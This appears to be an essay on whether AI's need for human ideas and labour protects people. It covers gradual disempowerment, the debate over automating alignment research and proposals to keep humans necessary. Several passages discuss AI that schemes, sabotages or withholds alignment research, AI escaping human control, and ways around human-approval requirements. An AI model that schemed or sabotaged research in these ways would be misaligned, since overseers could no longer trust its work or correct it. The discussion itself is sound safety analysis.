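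Research could also stay slow for reasons that have little to do with human ideas. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a company with huge numbers of AI researchers would still need ways to divide their work and combine the results. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI will need real-world experience to learn skills such as research taste. A researcher named Davidson, quoted in the same article, disagrees and expects that "the market economy will find a way" around the shortage of data.

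### Usefulness as influence

Another hope is that ordinary people will keep some power because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An institution that treats these people badly enough loses their work, so they have influence even between elections.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this influence without ever seizing power. A government that relied on AI instead of its citizens' labour would have little incentive to represent them. AI would also give governments more influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise against them. Each loss could make the others worse. For example, people with less money would have less say in politics, which would make it harder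 for them to get a share of the money.

Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. They think it could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and might lose the power to claim them. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, because the designers would work for institutions that no longer needed most people.

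People could keep only a small part of this influence by supplying hypotheses. Few people propose scientific hypotheses for a living, so if that were the last job for which AI needed people, only a few researchers would still have influence. Everyone else would have lost theirs earlier, as AI became cheaper than people in one job after another.

Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would lose their wages but not their property. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might keep those wages low, or governments could tax them. The owners could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and only a few governments and companies would need to agree on a response. Davidson thinks a few people gaining most of the power is much more likely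 than everyone losing it. He guesses that if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

People who take gradual disempowerment more seriously doubt that ownership would protect anyone for long. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and someone whose work nobody wants can't earn back lost savings as a worker can. People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name, although the monarch has long had no real say in how the government spends them. English landowners had most of the land and the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet much of the new wealth went to others.

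The monarchy example also supports Davidson to some extent, because kings seldom gave up power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II lost his throne. If today's owners and leaders resisted as hard, disempowerment would not be gradual, and people would notice it. But Davidson's reply mainly reassures people who own capital. He agrees that people without it could lose most of their economic power, so the two sides differ less on this point than they seem.

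In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and change course. They may do so before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore expects some of the worst disruption to come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI.

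This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but people need power to resist effectively. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Voters, consumers and protesters have other kinds of power, but resistance is likely to achieve more while institutions still depend on people's work. If Jedlička is right that people will react early, they may still have that advantage when they do.

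### People supply the concepts, and AI does the research

Alignment research might be too large a job for people to finish in time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith proposes first building AI systems that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that a company builds before the finished version. An alignment MVP would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence and could then help people build one.

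People's role in the plan depends on how they can check each kind of research. Some research can be scored, such as the weak-teacher problem, where Claude agents scored 0.97. Other research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can support or undermine a hypothesis. Carlsmith calls the rest *conceptual research*, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include working out how a future AI might deceive its makers and judging whether a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, omits something.

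People have often failed to agree on conceptual questions. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways to check conceptual research. One method would be to have two AIs debate a question with a known answer and see whether a person who doesn't know the answer can pick the right side. Another would be to train an AI on easy problems and test whether it stays reliable on harder ones that people can still check. If these methods worked, people could start to trust AI with conceptual research too.

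Until then, people would supply most of the concepts that experiments cannot test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP would not take any major new concepts, so a fairly small number of experts might be enough. People could also keep supervising AIs that were better researchers than they were, as long as their supervision still made the work safer.

Experiments on AI research give mixed support for relying on people to supply ideas. Chen and colleagues found that experts' ideas made no detectable difference to AI agents that had a score to improve. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no such score, and they dropped reasonable hypotheses after poor tests. This suggests that people may contribute more by judging whether an idea has been tested properly than by coming up with it.

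The plan requires people to tell good research from bad, which can be difficult even if the AI is trying to help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, because alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise. Suppose a safety assessment depends on 20 conclusions, and each has a 95% chance of being right. If errors in them are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only

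0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

The plan also requires AI that isn't *scheming* (secretly pursuing its own aims). A scheming AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. This would be easiest in conceptual research, where people would have the most trouble noticing it.

Unlike the other plans, which rely on AI's need for people as a protection, this one aims to end that need once people have good grounds to trust the AI. The danger is that *capabilities research*, which makes AI more powerful, will stop needing people before alignment research does. One reader of the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, pointed out that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgment to assess alignment. Companies can also usually recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable,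 but may not recover from an alignment failure.

If people still had to supply ten days of ideas for each alignment project but only one for each capabilities project, the capabilities projects in the earlier example would run more than five times as fast. Alignment research would then fall further behind because it relied more on people for ideas.

### Proposals to keep people necessary

Some people want to keep AI dependent on humans. Under one proposal for "symbiosis", developers would train AI on material stressing that people build it, program it and supply its electricity, so that it would see harming them as harming itself. People do all of these things today, but an AI that could run its own power stations and write its own programs would have good reason to stop believing that it needs them. Developers could prevent that only by giving the AI false beliefs about its own situation.

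Another proposal is to design institutions and AI systems so that they can't work without people. A bank vault that needs two keys gives the second keyholder power, although turning a key takes no special skill. A laboratory could similarly require a person to choose each research question, even if its AI would choose better. This would protect people as long as nobody could get around the requirement, but a very capable AI or a hurried manager might.

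A third group of proposals has almost the opposite aim. An aligned AI would help people govern themselves until they no longer needed it. This might prevent people from becoming dependent on AI, but developers would first need to solve the alignment problem to give an AI this aim.

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, has raised concerns about automating science. NYU's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports his view that AI systems that generate hypotheses and read the literature raise questions about the future role of human researchers. One reason to preserve that role is that many people find research meaningful. This reason would still hold if AI became better at research, just as people still enjoy chess although computers beat them. But preserving the role for this reason would not make AI safer, because people could go on doing science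 for its own sake while a company's AI did far more powerful research elsewhere.

In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Chenhao Tan (2025) of the University of Chicago argues that people must keep deciding which discoveries matter, because science has no value apart from what people want and need. Nobody can test every idea, so scientists constantly have to decide what deserves money and attention. Tan accepts that AI may become effective at some of these decisions but argues that it can't be accountable for them. Tan therefore thinks AI should widen the range of ideas, while people choose among them, evaluate the results and take responsibility. Tan's group has built a website, Hypogenic.ai, to help scientists do this.

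Tan also predicts that AI will not replace human scientists. Evidence about what AI can do could disprove that prediction, but not the argument about values. Even if an AI could forecast exactly how many people would benefit from research on a rare fatal disease and on a common painful one, neither the forecast nor better hypotheses about the diseases would settle how much a life counts against years of pain. People might ask the AI for advice or let it decide, but they would still be choosing to rely on it.

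Tan's argument gives people a reason to keep control of science, but it doesn't protect them from an AI with other values. If the importance of a discovery depends on what someone cares about, an AI that cared about something else would rank discoveries differently without making a factual mistake. The argument would therefore give it no reason to leave people in control.

### Using the time that dependence buys

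Safety plans that rely on AI needing people tend to weaken as AI improves. The systems that most need people are also the least dangerous. Carlsmith expects that AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research at the level of the best experts. If so, AI could stop needing human ideas in that field at about the time people most needed protection.

The timing may be less neat in practice, because AI improves unevenly. An AI might be able to break into computer systems while it still needed biologists to suggest experiments, and that need would do little to stop it from breaking in.

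The best reply is that temporary dependence can still give people time to prepare. For a few years to be enough for alignment, they would need to find reliable ways to check research that can't be scored, and ways to detect or prevent scheming. They would also need to collect good examples of alignment research, adapt AI systems to the work and set aside enough computing power for it. Carlsmith treats shortages of time, data and effort as serious threats to the plan, even if every technical idea in it works.

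People face a separate deadline for protecting their influence. If institutions listen to them because of their work, they should secure rights and income that don't depend on that work before it loses its value, perhaps through wider ownership of AI companies or a legal claim to part of the income from AI. Davidson is less worried about the timing, because a gradual problem gives people a chance to understand it and respond as it develops. But they can respond only if they still have enough power to act once the problem is obvious.

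Competition makes it hard for companies to extend the time voluntarily. In the earlier example, a company that insisted on ten days of human ideas for each project would complete fewer than one-fifth as many projects as a rival that insisted on one day. Its managers might want to keep people involved but still reduce their role to avoid falling behind. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit.

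A limit that applied to every leading company would remove much of this pressure, if outsiders could check that companies obeyed it. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how much it spends on computing power compared with staff. Companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence. A company could easily satisfy a rule that only counted people by paying them to approve work they didn't understand, but comprehension audits would make that harder.

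Governments could also slow AI research without relying on its need for people. Bodkin and colleagues describe proposals to cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, and to make them wait before using a new model to develop the next one. These rules could still work after human ideas stopped being useful, but they would need enforcement and agreement among the countries with leading AI companies. That agreement may be easier to reach while AI companies still need their researchers, who can refuse to keep working without it.
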